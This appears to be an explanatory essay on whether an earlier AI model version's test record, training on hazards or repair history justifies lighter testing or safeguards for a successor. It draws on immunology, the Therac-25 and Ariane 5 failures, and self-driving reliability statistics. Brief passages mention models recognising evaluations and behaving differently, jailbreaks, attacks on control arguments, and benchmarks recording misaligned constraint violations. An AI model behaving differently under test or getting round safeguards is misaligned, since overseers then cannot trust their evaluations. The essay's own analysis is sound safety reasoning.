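# Does earlier safety testing or exposure reduce the need for later AI safeguards?

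## What earlier testing and exposure can tell us about a new version

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts in training and then runs inside a product. The developer also adds safeguards, which are measures to prevent or limit harm. These include training the model to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring, running it in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) and restricting access. A model version is a particular set of weights together with its settings, tools and safeguards, so a later release is a different version even if it keeps the same name. Companies, government institutes and outside evaluators test versions before release. After release, users do things with the model that no tester tried, some of those things go badly, and the developer fixes what it can. By the time a new version is ready, there is usually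 prior evidence, meaning results from tests, deployment or incidents involving an earlier version.

One view is that the next version of a model should need fewer tests or lighter safeguards if the current one has passed its tests, has trained on examples of a hazard, or has been fixed by its developer after public failures. This reasoning resembles acquired immunity, in which one infection protects against the next.

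Evaluators have practical reasons to rely on some earlier test results. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes short testing windows, limited access to the models, expensive benchmarks, and cyber tests that are too easy for the newest models. Under those conditions, repeating a test whose result nobody doubts leaves less time for tests whose results are uncertain. But it is hard to know which earlier results can be relied on for a new version.

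### Three claims and three decisions

Testing shows people how a model behaves without changing its weights. Training a model on a hazard does change its weights, so it may also change how the model behaves later. Two examples are immunization (training a model to resist learning or showing a harmful behaviour later) and inoculation prompting (asking for an unwanted trait in the training prompt, so that the model doesn't show it without that prompt). When a deployed model fails and developers repair it, people learn from the failure, and the repair may change the weights or only a filter in front of the model.

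The last of these has a serious defence. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by alignment researchers at the AI company Anthropic, starts from the possibility that nobody will solve alignment, the problem of making a system reliably pursue what its developers intend. It argues that developers could still catch a misaligned model and fix it, much as the bumpers on a bowling lane keep a badly aimed ball out of the gutter. But the strategy gives top priority to building and testing the safeguards that make this correction possible. A record of successful repairs would then be partly a result of those safeguards, so it is a questionable reason to remove them.

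A developer may use earlier results to justify running fewer tests on the new version, weakening a safeguard (for example, monitoring a tenth of the traffic instead of all of it), or removing the safeguard altogether. Skipping a test loses information but leaves existing protection in place. Removing a filter ends its protection immediately, and the developer learns how much the filter was preventing from what happens afterward. Evidence that is good enough to justify skipping a test may therefore be far too weak to justify removing a filter. Skipping a test is also less risky while monitoring continues, because monitoring may catch what the test would have found. If the developer cuts both because of the same earlier result, it has no remaining check to show that the result no longer holds.

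### Why a clean result was clean

If a tester asks a model for something dangerous and it produces nothing dangerous, evaluators need to know why before they can tell what the result means for a successor. They distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities, which are its behavioural tendencies. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. A model may be capable of instructing somebody in making a biological weapon and still refrain. Evaluators also consider affordances, which are what the model's surroundings let it do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives internet access, running code and prompting other AI systems as examples, and adds that affordances partly determine how close a system gets to the ceiling of its capabilities.

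A model may produce a clean test result because it can't do harm, isn't inclined to, or is stopped by a safeguard. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same division among the grounds for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It calls these grounds inability, trustworthiness and control, and explains what each assumes.

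To show that a model is unable to cause a particular harm, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists the ways the model could cause it and designs harmless proxy tasks that the model would have to manage first. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on worked examples of those tasks, to check that the ability is missing and not just hidden. Even if the model fails thoroughly, the result is evidence only about its current abilities. The developer must also argue that the model will stay incapable as people modify it and build better software around it. Clymer and colleagues note that such software, called scaffolding, has repeatedly made language models more capable. They suggest leaving a margin of safety by showing that the model also fails at much easier versions of the task.

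For several years, the usual argument that a model was safe was that it lacked the ability to cause serious harm. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written early in 2025, called this "safety-through-incompetence" and gave an example of how quickly the argument could stop holding. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview was scoring 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against roughly 79% for human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris, who works on evaluations at Redwood Research, predicted that inability arguments would fail within the year, which was close to what happened. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models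 would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

A test result that depends on how a model tends to behave can stop holding even if the model becomes no more capable. Further training may change the tendency, or the model may meet a situation unlike those in the test. Clymer and colleagues highlight distribution shift, where deployment differs from the evaluation, and rare inputs that testers didn't sample. Models may also be able to tell when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, so good behaviour in a test may not represent behaviour elsewhere.

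Safeguards stop holding when somebody removes them or gets round them, and the second of these ties them back to capability. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that a control argument assumes the red team's attacks are at least as good as any the system could devise. As the system approaches expert level, that becomes hard to defend. So a rise in capability can end inability and weaken a safeguard in the same step. (Refusal training straddles the categories: it is a safeguard that works by changing a propensity, so later training can erode it and a clever phrasing can evade it.)

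However, the same objection does not defeat every ground. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) re-examines a Google DeepMind safety case that relied on inability, and extends it with control measures. It rates the objection that a model might recognise the evaluation and adjust its behaviour as high for the inability branch and inapplicable to the control branches. If nobody recorded the ground for an old result, a reviewer cannot tell which objections apply to it.

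### An invented example

Testers ask version 1 of a model to break into a practice network, which takes ten consecutive steps. Version 1 has a 60% chance of completing each step, and one failure ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing is 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6%. The testers switch off the product's filter and run fifty attempts. All fifty fail, which had a 74% chance of happening, and the testers report a clean result.

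Even for version 1, after fifty failures in fifty attempts, the true success rate could still be nearly 6% at 95% confidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says more generally that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

Version 2 completes each step 95% of the time, so its chance of finishing all ten is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%. Suppose also that both versions ship with the same filter, which stops nine in ten such requests and works equally well on both.

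| | Success per step | Whole task, filter off | Whole task, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 60% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Version 2 | 95% | 60% | 6% |

Harm per request rises a hundredfold even though the filter works as well as before. With version 1 the filter looked almost unnecessary, since removing it would have raised the number of requests that end in harm from 6 in 10,000 to 6 in 1,000. With version 2, removing it raises that number from 6 in 100 to 60 in 100. The developer would be wrong to remove the filter because of version 1's clean record, and just as wrong to credit the filter with that record and leave it unchanged. The fifty attempts also provide little evidence about propensity, because a model that usually fails by the second step rarely reaches the point where it might have declined to go on.

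Earlier test results can still help a developer decide whether to test a new version. If the testers had recorded single steps as well as completed break-ins, they would have seen that version 1 succeeded at 60% of steps. A successor would need to succeed at only 79% to complete one attempt in ten. That gap is small, which is a good reason to run the test again on any successor. If version 1 had instead succeeded at only one step in twenty, even a fivefold improvement in that rate would leave about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a break-in. A developer with good reason to expect a smaller improvement could reasonably skip the full test and spend the time elsewhere.

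### The comparison with immunity

*Variation in the basal immune state and implications for disease* defines immune memory as the immune system's ability to respond faster and more strongly to a second infection. This memory is specific to particular features of the pathogen, called antigens. In influenza, the features that antibodies mostly target are often the ones that mutate, so memory from earlier infections matches the virus less well over time.

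Covid-19 offers unusually good measurements of how much protection remains after such a change. *Past SARS-CoV-2 infection protection against re-infection* (Stein, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2023) pooled 65 studies from 19 countries. A past infection cut the risk of reinfection by more than 82% on average for the ancestral, alpha, beta and delta variants, but by only 45.3% for omicron BA.1, with an uncertainty interval from 17.3% to 76.1%. Protection against reinfection also waned, from 85.2% at four weeks to 78.6% at forty weeks for the ancestral, alpha and delta variants together, and to 36.1% at forty weeks for BA.1. Protection against severe disease held up much better, at 88.9% for BA.1 at forty weeks.

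An older infection was usually an infection with an older variant, so the effect of time since infection is easy to confuse with the effect of differences between variants. British data in *Risk of SARS-CoV-2 reinfection during multiple Omicron variant waves* help to separate the two. Infection with a more recent variant protected better than infection with an earlier one, even where the time since infection overlapped.

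Exposure can also shape later responses in ways that do not help. In 1960 Thomas Francis Jr described "original antigenic sin", in which adults exposed to a new influenza strain kept producing mainly antibodies against the strain of their childhood. According to *The Power of First Impressions*, the immune system recalls old memory cells in preference to making antibodies that fit the new virus. Researchers now mostly call this imprinting, and they disagree about how it works and how much harm it does. It can also be an advantage. *In search of a pan-coronavirus vaccine* reports that people appear better protected against influenza subtypes similar to the one that circulated when they were first exposed. *Immune Imprinting Across Respiratory Virus Infection, Vaccination, and Passive Immunization* distinguishes the memory, which may protect, from the bias towards the first antigen, which may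 be neutral or restrictive.

Earlier exposure to dengue can make a later infection worse. Infection protects against the same serotype, or type of the virus. According to *The Complexity of a Dengue Vaccine*, protection against the other serotypes lasts only a month or two and disease is milder for some months more, but after that a second infection with a different serotype carries a higher risk of severe illness. *Dengue Virus and the Host Immune System* cites rates of severe dengue of 7.8% in patients with a previous diagnosis and 3.8% in first infections. One suspected mechanism is that antibodies left from the earlier infection bind the new virus without neutralising it and help it enter cells.

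Some of this applies to AI models. Prior evidence is specific to the hazard that people tested, and it should count for more when the new version and its use resemble the old. Safeguards may still work well against one harm but not another, much as past infection protects better against severe disease than against reinfection, so a single verdict on a version's "safety record" hides these differences. Medicine also shows that relying on exposure can be sensible policy when protection has been measured and the reliance is time-limited. The EU's Covid certificate accepted a documented infection in place of vaccination for 180 days, and Stein and colleagues thought their findings supported treating the two alike.

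The comparison breaks down first over memory. A person who recovers from an infection has a changed immune system, whereas a model that has answered ten thousand test prompts has exactly the weights it had before. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the tested model as a fixed object, which does not learn from its users either, and whose evaluation stays valid until the next update. A closer medical counterpart of a test would be a blood sample. It may tell the doctor a great deal, and it leaves the patient no more resistant than before. What memory there is sits in the developer's records, and it protects nobody until someone acts on it. (Training on a hazard does change the weights, and for that claim the comparison is at least of the right kind.)

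The analogy with immunity is also inexact because immunity concerns one body that meets a changing threat, whereas an AI developer replaces the model itself, and the new model's own abilities may be the threat. A fixed set of weights does not forget over time the way antibodies fade, but old evidence about it becomes a poorer match for present conditions. If dengue has a counterpart here, it lies in people's decisions, since a developer that trusts an outdated clean result and removes a filter may end up less protected than one that never ran the test. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) used biological immunity as the model for safe-by-coevolution, their proposal for addressing the growing gap between capabilities and safety work. The name suggests defences that keep changing with the system, rather than fewer defences because of past exposure.

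### Why hazards change between versions

Earlier test results may not hold for a new version, most obviously because it may have new capabilities. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. Two versions can therefore differ in what they can do even when they share most of their training history or the same weights.

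Propensities can also change between versions, for better or worse. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested predecessor and successor models from nine product families on the same forty scenarios, with the same four judges. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell in five successors and rose in four. The largest rises were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, the only two regressions the study claims with statistical confidence. Forty scenarios is a small set, but these two regressions show that a successor is not always as safe as its predecessor. *PropensityBench* (2025) also found that general capability was largely unrelated to the tendency to misuse dangerous tools under pressure, so greater capability is not good evidence that a successor is safer.

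Comparing only two versions of a model can hide a regression between them. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracked the gap between code that works and code that is also secure over several generations of models. With fifty attempts per task, the gap widened at the middle stage for the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot families and then narrowed. A comparison of the first and newest versions would show only the narrowing. The widening also does not appear when each model gets a single attempt per task. A developer that relaxed its checks after the first version would have done so just before the gap widened.

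Changing a model's tools or permissions can make it more or less dangerous without any retraining. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends evaluating the configuration the developer will deploy, including retained memory, tool policies and workflows, because these can change behaviour while the weights stay the same. For example, a chatbot that gives bad advice on deleting files could delete the files itself if it were connected to a company's storage.

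As an example of distribution shift, Clymer and colleagues say that users may collectively put far more effort into finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) than the evaluators did. Users can try jailbreaks that worked on version 1 as soon as version 2 is released, and a new product may bring in users with different aims. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of such attacks has been falling but remains relatively high, so better safeguards do help, though less than a test in which a small team found no jailbreaks might suggest.

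Finally, a safeguard may fit only the model for which its developer built it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes an update that rescales the numbers in which a robot's controller expresses its movements. An unchanged safety limit written on the old scale may then correspond to a different movement. Filters and monitors for language models may have a similar problem. For example, a monitor that has learned how an older model writes out its plans may not recognise a newer model's plans. According to *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), safety evidence carries over only while its assumptions and statistical bounds remain valid. Checking this requires knowing which version produced the evidence and which is now running, and outsiders often have to ask for that information. The checklist in *Silent Updates* (2026) includes whether anyone can use public information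 to match a deployed model to a published safety evaluation, and whether the provider repeats that evaluation when it updates the model.

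## Therac-25 and Ariane 5, two failures of reused software

Engineers had to decide how far to trust an earlier version's record long before AI companies did. In two cases, software that had injured nobody in one machine contributed to disaster in that machine's successor. The manufacturer of the Therac-25 radiation machine cited past testing and use when it left remaining software errors out of a safety analysis. Engineers on the Ariane 5 rocket left a guidance unit out of a full flight simulation partly because they considered it already qualified.

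### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses. The standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. In X-ray mode, the electrons struck a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the resulting X-rays. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray mode needed about a hundred times the electron current. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The basic hazard was a beam at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position.

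AECL's earlier Therac-20, built with the French company CGR, had hardware protection against this. Independent circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks (devices that block operation in an unsafe state) guarded the rest of the machine. The Therac-20 could run without its computer, which only added convenience. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25, and replaced many of the interlocks with software checks, including those that confirmed the turntable's position.

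Leveson and Turner don't report that AECL justified this decision by the Therac-20's record. They suggest that companies making such choices think hardware backups aren't worth the expense, or trust software more than hardware. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained routines from the Therac-20. In its March 1983 safety analysis, however, AECL assumed that simulator testing and field use had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in a hundred billion, without explaining the number. The commercial Therac-25 had been available only since late 1982, so it can have contributed little of that field use.

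The Therac-20 contained one of the software faults that later killed patients treated with the Therac-25. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, fuses blew and breakers tripped on a Therac-20 as often as three times a week when a new class began, and then hardly at all for months. After the Therac-25 accidents, the school's physicist, Frank Borger, found that new students edited the treatment settings in unusual ways and that some of those edits triggered this fault. The Therac-20's protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance there.

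### One overdose, step by step

On 21 March 1986, a man came to a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, for his ninth treatment, a dose of 180 rads of electrons to his back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e" for electron, and pressed the return key to move through the remaining fields, all within eight seconds.

The program had already looked up the X-ray settings and begun adjusting the machine's bending magnets, which takes about eight seconds. A timing routine ran once for each magnet and was supposed to detect any edits during that time. But it checked for edits only while a particular flag was set, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first run. The program therefore missed her correction and kept the X-ray settings. A separate part of the program, which positioned the turntable, detected the correction and moved the turntable to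 the electron position. Leveson and Turner found no check in the software for a mismatch between the settings and the turntable position.

The screen showed the corrected prescription and the message "beam ready", so the operator turned the beam on. The machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the centre's manuals did not explain. It also displayed a dose of only 6 of the 202 units requested, because the intense beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose. The machine classed the event as a pause, which an operator could clear with one key. She had seen many pauses, none of which had hurt anyone, and she pressed the key.

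The patient was in a shielded room with the video monitor unplugged and the audio monitor broken. He felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him. Later simulations put the overdose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads over about a centimetre, or roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose. He died five months later. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, so the centre put the machine back into service, and on 11 April the same fault fatally injured another patient. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the error at will by editing the treatment data quickly.

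The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first of these accidents. During that time the operator got faster with practice. So even on a single machine with unchanged software, the conditions that produced a good safety record can change as people get used to the machine.

AECL's repairs also gave people too much confidence. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the failure. It modified the switch arrangement and the software, and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed burns that December, hospital staff did not believe the machine could be responsible, partly because of that figure.

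In January 1987, a second Yakima patient received an overdose because of a different software fault. A one-byte counter, whose maximum value is 255, rolled over to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and on that pass the program skipped its check of the turntable. AECL said changes it had planned after Tyler, but not yet installed, would have prevented the accident. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not be relied on for safety. The final repair plan included a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, and further interlocks for the turntable equipment.

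### Ariane 5 flight 501

Ariane 5 was a new European rocket, and its first flight, on 4 June 1996, lasted about 40 seconds. *Ariane 501* (1996), a statement from the European Space Agency (ESA), records that the rocket veered off course at about 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded. ESA and the French space agency CNES appointed the independent Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, which reported its findings in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

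The fault lay in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends the results to the main computer, which steers the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, one active and one on standby. Their design and software were practically the same as on Ariane 4.

Part of that software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. If a countdown stopped in its last seconds, this let the crew restart it without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. The project kept the feature so that the two rockets would share software, and the board presumed that engineers thought it unwise to change code that had worked well.

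One step of the alignment converted a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. A larger value causes an error. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause this error, but protecting every conversion would have taken computing time, and they had limited the unit's workload to 80%. They protected four variables and left the other three, including horizontal velocity, unprotected because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

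The reasoning was sound for Ariane 4, because the rocket's trajectory could not bring the number near the limit during the seconds after lift-off when the alignment software was running. Horizontal velocity built up five times as fast on Ariane 5. If the number grew in proportion to the velocity, any margin smaller than a factor of five would disappear.

About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number became too large. The standby unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The specification required each unit to shut down its processor after any such error, on the assumption that the cause would be a random hardware failure and the other unit could take over. The second unit gave no protection against a design error because it ran identical software. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data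 and swung the nozzles to their extreme position. Aerodynamic forces then tore the rocket apart and triggered its self-destruct system.

Nobody had tested the inertial unit with Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory. Such a test was possible on the ground, by feeding simulated acceleration signals to a unit on a rotating table, and the board concluded that it would have exposed the failure. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5 trajectory data out of the unit's specification, so the supplier was not required to test against them.

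The simulations of the complete flight offered another opportunity. The project had intended to include the real inertial units, but in 1992 it decided to replace them with software models, partly because the units were already considered fully qualified and partly for technical reasons. For example, the simulation facility could not generate test signals precise enough for checking navigation. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted these reasons as technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier qualification or use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit for the new rocket.

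### What each record covered

The earlier records were accurate. The editing fault had injured nobody on the Therac-20, and the conversion had never failed in this way on Ariane 4. To apply those records to a new machine, engineers also needed to know why nothing had gone wrong.

The Therac-20's software did go wrong, but the hardware prevented harm. Its safety record therefore reflected the software and its safeguards together, and was no evidence of what would happen if AECL used the software without them. On Ariane 4, the conversion was as unprotected as on Ariane 5, and it worked because the numbers stayed small. Its record therefore covered the software only within that operating range.

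Different checks would have caught these problems. The Therac-20 needed a review of how often its protective circuits had acted and why. Comparing the old and new machines' operating ranges would not have helped, because similar editing triggered the fault on both. For Ariane, the necessary check was to compare the new trajectory with the old limit. A log of failures prevented on Ariane 4 would have been empty. The inquiry board noted that the unit's specification did not state its operating restrictions, and said that such a statement should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

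AI developers can make the same two checks. They can look at what a filter has blocked before removing it, and they can compare the tasks testers tried with those a new product allows.

Reused software can still be unsafe after many uneventful uses. In *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, Leveson notes that the Therac-25's software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and argues that AECL mistook this reliability for safety. Engineers can learn from such a count how rarely a fault has caused trouble under one mix of uses, but that mix can change with new operators, inputs or surrounding equipment.

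### The case for reusing old code

Engineers can still have good reason to reuse software in a new machine. Years of use expose many faults and give people a chance to correct them, whereas new code has faults that nobody has had time to find. On this view, AECL and the Ariane partners were right to value working code, but they erred by neglecting the conditions under which it had worked.

The Ariane inquiry is largely consistent with that defence. The board recommended switching off the alignment function after lift-off, checking the code's hidden assumptions about the values it would receive, and testing with realistic trajectory data, but it did not recommend replacing the inertial software. In its final safety report, AECL also judged a complete rewrite of the Therac-25 software neither necessary nor advisable. Where inspection could not give high confidence in the code, the company added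 interlocks that did not depend on the computer. Leveson and Turner, however, think a rewrite with a clean, simple design may be safer in many cases.

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, rejects the belief that reused software is safe, or even safer than new software. She says that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, or mistakes about what the software needs to do, rather than from coding errors. If so, reuse may reduce coding errors but do little to prevent accidents. Ariane 5 fits her argument well because the specification left out the trajectory, but the Therac-25 fits it less well, since coding errors were directly involved.

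Relying on earlier tests is easiest to defend when the new conditions are the same as those tested, or less demanding. The inertial unit had passed rigorous environmental tests at levels beyond what engineers expected on Ariane 5. The inquiry board had no complaint about those tests, and there was little reason to repeat them. But the unit still needed to be tested against Ariane 5's trajectory, which was new.

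## How many old miles count after a self-driving software update

Engineers on Ariane 5 judged by argument alone how much an old record counted for a new rocket. Developers of self-driving cars must make a similar judgement whenever they update their software, and statisticians have tried to calculate how much the old miles should count. Their calculations start with a single software version that never changes.

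### The zero-failure rule

If a system has a probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. Once testers have seen enough trials without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. This takes about 3/p trials, or 2,995 for p = 1/1000. If the system fails once, they need about 4.7/p trials in total.

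The 95% means that a system that failed more often than p would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that this particular system is good enough also depends on what people knew about it beforehand.

Fatal accidents are so rare that the rule requires an enormous amount of driving. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per hundred million miles in 2013. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in a much-cited study that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least that safe. Strigini (2021) converts this to 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 vehicles. Waymo had driven only a little more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads when Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied the problem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational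 Testing*.

### Proven in use

A developer with a hundred cars would never get near 275 million miles on one version if every update set the count back to zero. Industrial safety standards come close to requiring such a reset. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles, both accept "proven in use" arguments, in which a good operating record supports the reuse of a component. But according to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the software binary and the microprocessor must be identical, and the record must cover a long period, such as a year or more under IEC 61508. These conditions are hard to meet for machine-learning components, which developers improve by retraining.

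Schäbe and Braband (2015) explain the reason for this strictness in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*. A software fault is present from the start but causes a failure only when an input triggers it. If inputs arrive at random from a stable environment, and failures are rare and independent, then failures happen at a constant average rate and the zero-failure rule applies. This requires that the environment be typical of the intended use and that somebody record every failure and every hour of operation. The component must also stay the same, and fixing a bug usually makes it count as a different component.

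The lowest of IEC 61508's four safety levels requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, the same number the zero-failure rule gives for a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours. On rough assumptions, Schäbe and Braband estimate that the Therac-25 had run for about 50,000 hours without an accident by the day before its first one, too few to qualify even for that level.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, say one might reasonably call the demand for an identical system "too Draconian". A small change means the old and new runs are no longer samples of the same process, and it can, though rarely, make a system far less reliable. They conclude that the old record is still relevant but slightly less so, and that the hard part is working out how much less.

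### Starting from what the assessor can defend

Bayesian inference is one way to do this. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But assessors rarely have grounds for a complete prior. When a test produces few or no failures, the answer can depend heavily on details of the prior that somebody chose for mathematical convenience.

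In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this car meets its design goal". Many priors fit that statement. Assessors use the one that gives the least favourable answer, so any other prior that fits would justify at least as much confidence.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a developer aims to build a car 100 times safer than the average human driver. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal, perhaps because of simulations and checks on simple backup systems. The assessor wants 95% confidence in a weaker claim, that the car is at least as safe as the average human driver.

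The least favourable prior puts the 90% on a car that only just meets the goal. It puts the other 10% on a car very slightly worse than the human average, because an unacceptable car of that kind is the hardest to expose by driving. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. With g for the goal and p for the human average, n clean miles change the odds as follows:

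odds after driving = odds before × ((1 − g) / (1 − p))^n

The odds have to rise by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles of driving. With 10% initial confidence that the car meets the goal, it would need 476 million miles, far more than in the RAND calculation.

The two calculations use different meanings of "confidence", but comparing them shows that the prior replaces about 206 million miles of driving, so it needs good grounds. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong an assessment made before operation can be.

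### Version A and version B

Zhao and colleagues then consider an update in which the developer replaces version A, which has driven a certain number of miles without a fatality, with version B. The assessor is still 90% confident that A meets the goal, but claims only a certain level of confidence that B's fatality rate is no worse than A's. The same mathematics applies when a car moves from one city to another.

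If the assessor is 80% confident that B is no worse, the least favourable prior has three cases:

| Case | Prior probability | After 69 million clean miles by A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both just meet the goal | 70% | 74% |
| A and B are both slightly worse than human drivers | 10% | 5% |
| A is nearly perfect, B is slightly worse than human drivers | 20% | 21% |

The 70% is the smallest possible overlap between the 90% and the 80%. A's 69 million miles without a fatality make it less likely that both versions are bad, because a bad A would have had less than an even chance of driving that far without one. But they are not evidence against a nearly perfect A followed by a bad B. A's miles therefore raise confidence in B only from 70% to 74%, and any further increase has to come from B's own driving.

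Zhao and colleagues report that B then needs about 170 million fatality-free miles, apparently read off a graph. Solving their formula gives 177 million. With 99% confidence that B is no worse, both the paper and the formula give about 19 million. The formula also gives results for other amounts of driving by A:

| Confidence that B is no worse | A has driven 0 miles | 69 million | 358 million | 10 billion |
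|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 194 million | 177 million | 161 million | 258 million |

*Fatality-free miles that B needs for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as the average human driver.*

At 80% confidence, A's record hardly reduces the number of miles B needs. B always needs at least about 161 million, and the requirement starts to rise again when A's record is very long. This is because ten billion clean miles are more likely from a nearly perfect A than from one that just meets the goal, and this prior pairs a nearly perfect A with a bad B.

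Oddly, B needs more miles than the 69 million that A needed by itself. Zhao and colleagues ask why an assessor wouldn't then discard A's record and assess B from scratch. They reply that throwing away knowledge may be unwise, and that A's assessment had an advantage that B's lacks. The assessor was 90% confident that A met the goal, but asserted nothing about B except that it was probably no worse than A. An assessor who could defend the same 90% for B directly would be back at 69 million miles. (In this passage the paper describes the claim as "100 times safer than humans". The bound in the calculation is the human average, and the factor of 100 belongs to the design goal.)

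With 99% confidence that the update is harmless, however, the updated version (B) needs no road testing to support the claim once the earlier version (A) has driven about 93 million miles. A developer who can show that an update is almost certainly harmless therefore has a sound statistical reason to rely on the earlier version's record.

Salako and colleagues considered an assessor who is also 90% confident that B meets the goal. They rounded the human average to one fatality per hundred million miles, which brings the requirement for a car assessed alone to 75.5 million miles. If A has driven that far and the assessor is 95% confident that B is no worse than A, their formula requires about 51 million miles from B, a third less. If the assessor is only 80% confident that B is no worse, the formula gives about 88 million, so A's record doesn't reduce the requirement.

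These results come from a deliberately pessimistic method, and a developer might object that nobody expects a nearly perfect A to produce a bad B. Salako and colleagues agree that the assessor can rule this out with an additional assumption, such as that B is equally likely to be an improvement however reliable A was. But the assessor needs evidence for that assumption, and the researchers call it unethical and dangerous to choose whichever assumption gives the best result.

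They also describe evidence that could support confidence that B improves on A. If B is A with some known bugs fixed, the assessor can look up how often such fixes have made similar systems worse. The case is stronger if B is A with an independent safety monitor added, since B should then fail only in situations where A would also have failed.

### A ceiling on confidence from the old version

A simpler calculation shows why A's miles eventually stop helping. Suppose the developer knows for certain that A meets the safety target, and there is an 80% chance that B is no worse than A. Let q be the probability that B meets the target even if it is worse than A. Then:

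confidence in B = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × q

To reach 95% confidence, q must be at least 0.75. More driving by A cannot help, because the calculation already treats A as certain to meet the target. If the developer knows nothing about how B would perform if it were worse than A, the confidence it can defend stays at 80%. If the chance that B is no worse than A were 90%, q would have to be at least 0.5, and if that chance were 95%, q could be zero. These figures assume that A's good record doesn't change the chance that B is an improvement, which is the extra assertion that Salako and colleagues discuss.

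The developer can get past the ceiling by driving B. If q starts at zero, the odds that B meets the target are 4 to 1, and they must rise by a factor of 4.75 to reach 19 to 1. For the human-average target, that takes about 143 million fatality-free miles, if B's fatality rate is negligible whenever it is no worse than A's. The developer can also study the update to find out whether it could have made anything worse. Either would be a better use of effort than driving A another hundred million miles.

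A small remaining doubt can also account for most of the overall risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a system with a 90% chance of having a mishap rate of one in ten million missions and a 10% chance of having a rate of one in a hundred. The average risk is about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance of the higher rate.

### Reusing evidence when the seasons change

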